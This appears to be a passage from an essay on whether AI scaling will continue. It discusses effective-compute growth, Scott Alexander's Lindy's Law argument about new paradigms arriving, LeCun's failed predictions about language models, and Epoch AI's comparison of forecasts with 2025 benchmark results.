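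They round this down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for 45 percent of the growth, so what they call scaling includes much that the scale view, strictly defined, does not. They attribute the algorithmic gains mostly to many small changes, whereas Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain at large scale to the transformer.

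In their account, scaling can do a lot even if the best models stop improving. If the cost of compute for a fixed task falls fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years, and far more copies of a model can run at once. They don't claim to know how compute turns into new abilities. Scaling laws have been accurate over limited ranges but sometimes break down, and each further gain might require exponentially more compute. They think the current paradigm could reach its limits by the end of the decade.

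They discuss a shortage of good data as one obstacle and suggest training on data that agents generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. The scaling route would then depend on closed loops, much as Silver and Sutton propose.

### Would a new paradigm take long?

People who think that language models can't become AGI often conclude that AGI must be far away. The writer Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a paradigm is a years old, the chance that nothing comparable arrives in the next t years is

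a / (a + t)

The transformer dates from 2017 and modern deep learning, by his count, from 2010. The formula gives:

| Advance as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander stresses the 25 percent column, because three to five years is about as long as believers in language models expect AGI to take. The last column, from the same formula, gives the same 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 or 48 years. The rule therefore refutes certainty about a long delay, but it can't justify confidence in a short one. It also assumes that the next big advance will be the one AGI needs.

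Alexander also argues, without relying on Lindy's Law, that a successor to the transformer could be developed faster because the computers for it already exist. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up. If scaling stalled, he argues, laboratories would try the alternatives they already have and continue from there. This is plausible for a new way to train on text, but less so for world models or robots, which lack data as well as compute. Alexander doesn't sell AI, but he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, so his reputation is partly at stake.

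### How past forecasts turned out

Specific predictions of what language models could never do have fared badly. In 2022 LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Language models were soon answering such questions correctly. In 2023 he argued that they were doomed by accumulating errors. If each token has a chance ε of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

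(1 − ε)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1 percent per token, a 1,000-token answer would be right about once in 23,000 attempts. Yet reasoning models now write many thousands of tokens and often end with the right answer, because they can notice a mistake and go back. The formula's arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that errors are permanent. Reinforcement learning did much to strengthen this self-correction, so the models' success doesn't refute LeCun's more careful claim that scaling alone won't be enough.

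Claims that bigger base models would be enough have also held up poorly, though few people made them without qualification. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote in 2022 that "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!", but he also listed better memory, more kinds of data and greater efficiency as work still to be done. GPT-4.5 was the closest test of size without reasoning training, and a small reasoning model beat it easily at competition mathematics.

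Announcements that scaling had ended were premature too. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company, called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Yet Pachocki's figures show OpenAI's pretraining loss falling faster in 2026 than in the preceding years. If gw's explanation is right, Sutskever was partly right, because delayed scaling and accumulated research both contributed to the faster fall.

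Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". In late 2026 the leading models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, but his claim is hard to refute because he said only that AGI could come that early.

Numerical forecasts are easier to check. Epoch AI compared the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Test | Score when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
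|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters expected rapid progress and were mostly right, but they were a self-selected group, largely early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. We therefore can't tell who is right about AGI from how well they predict next year's scores. We can tell even less about what causes progress, since a forecaster can extend a trend without knowing whether parameters, data, compute or feedback is driving it.
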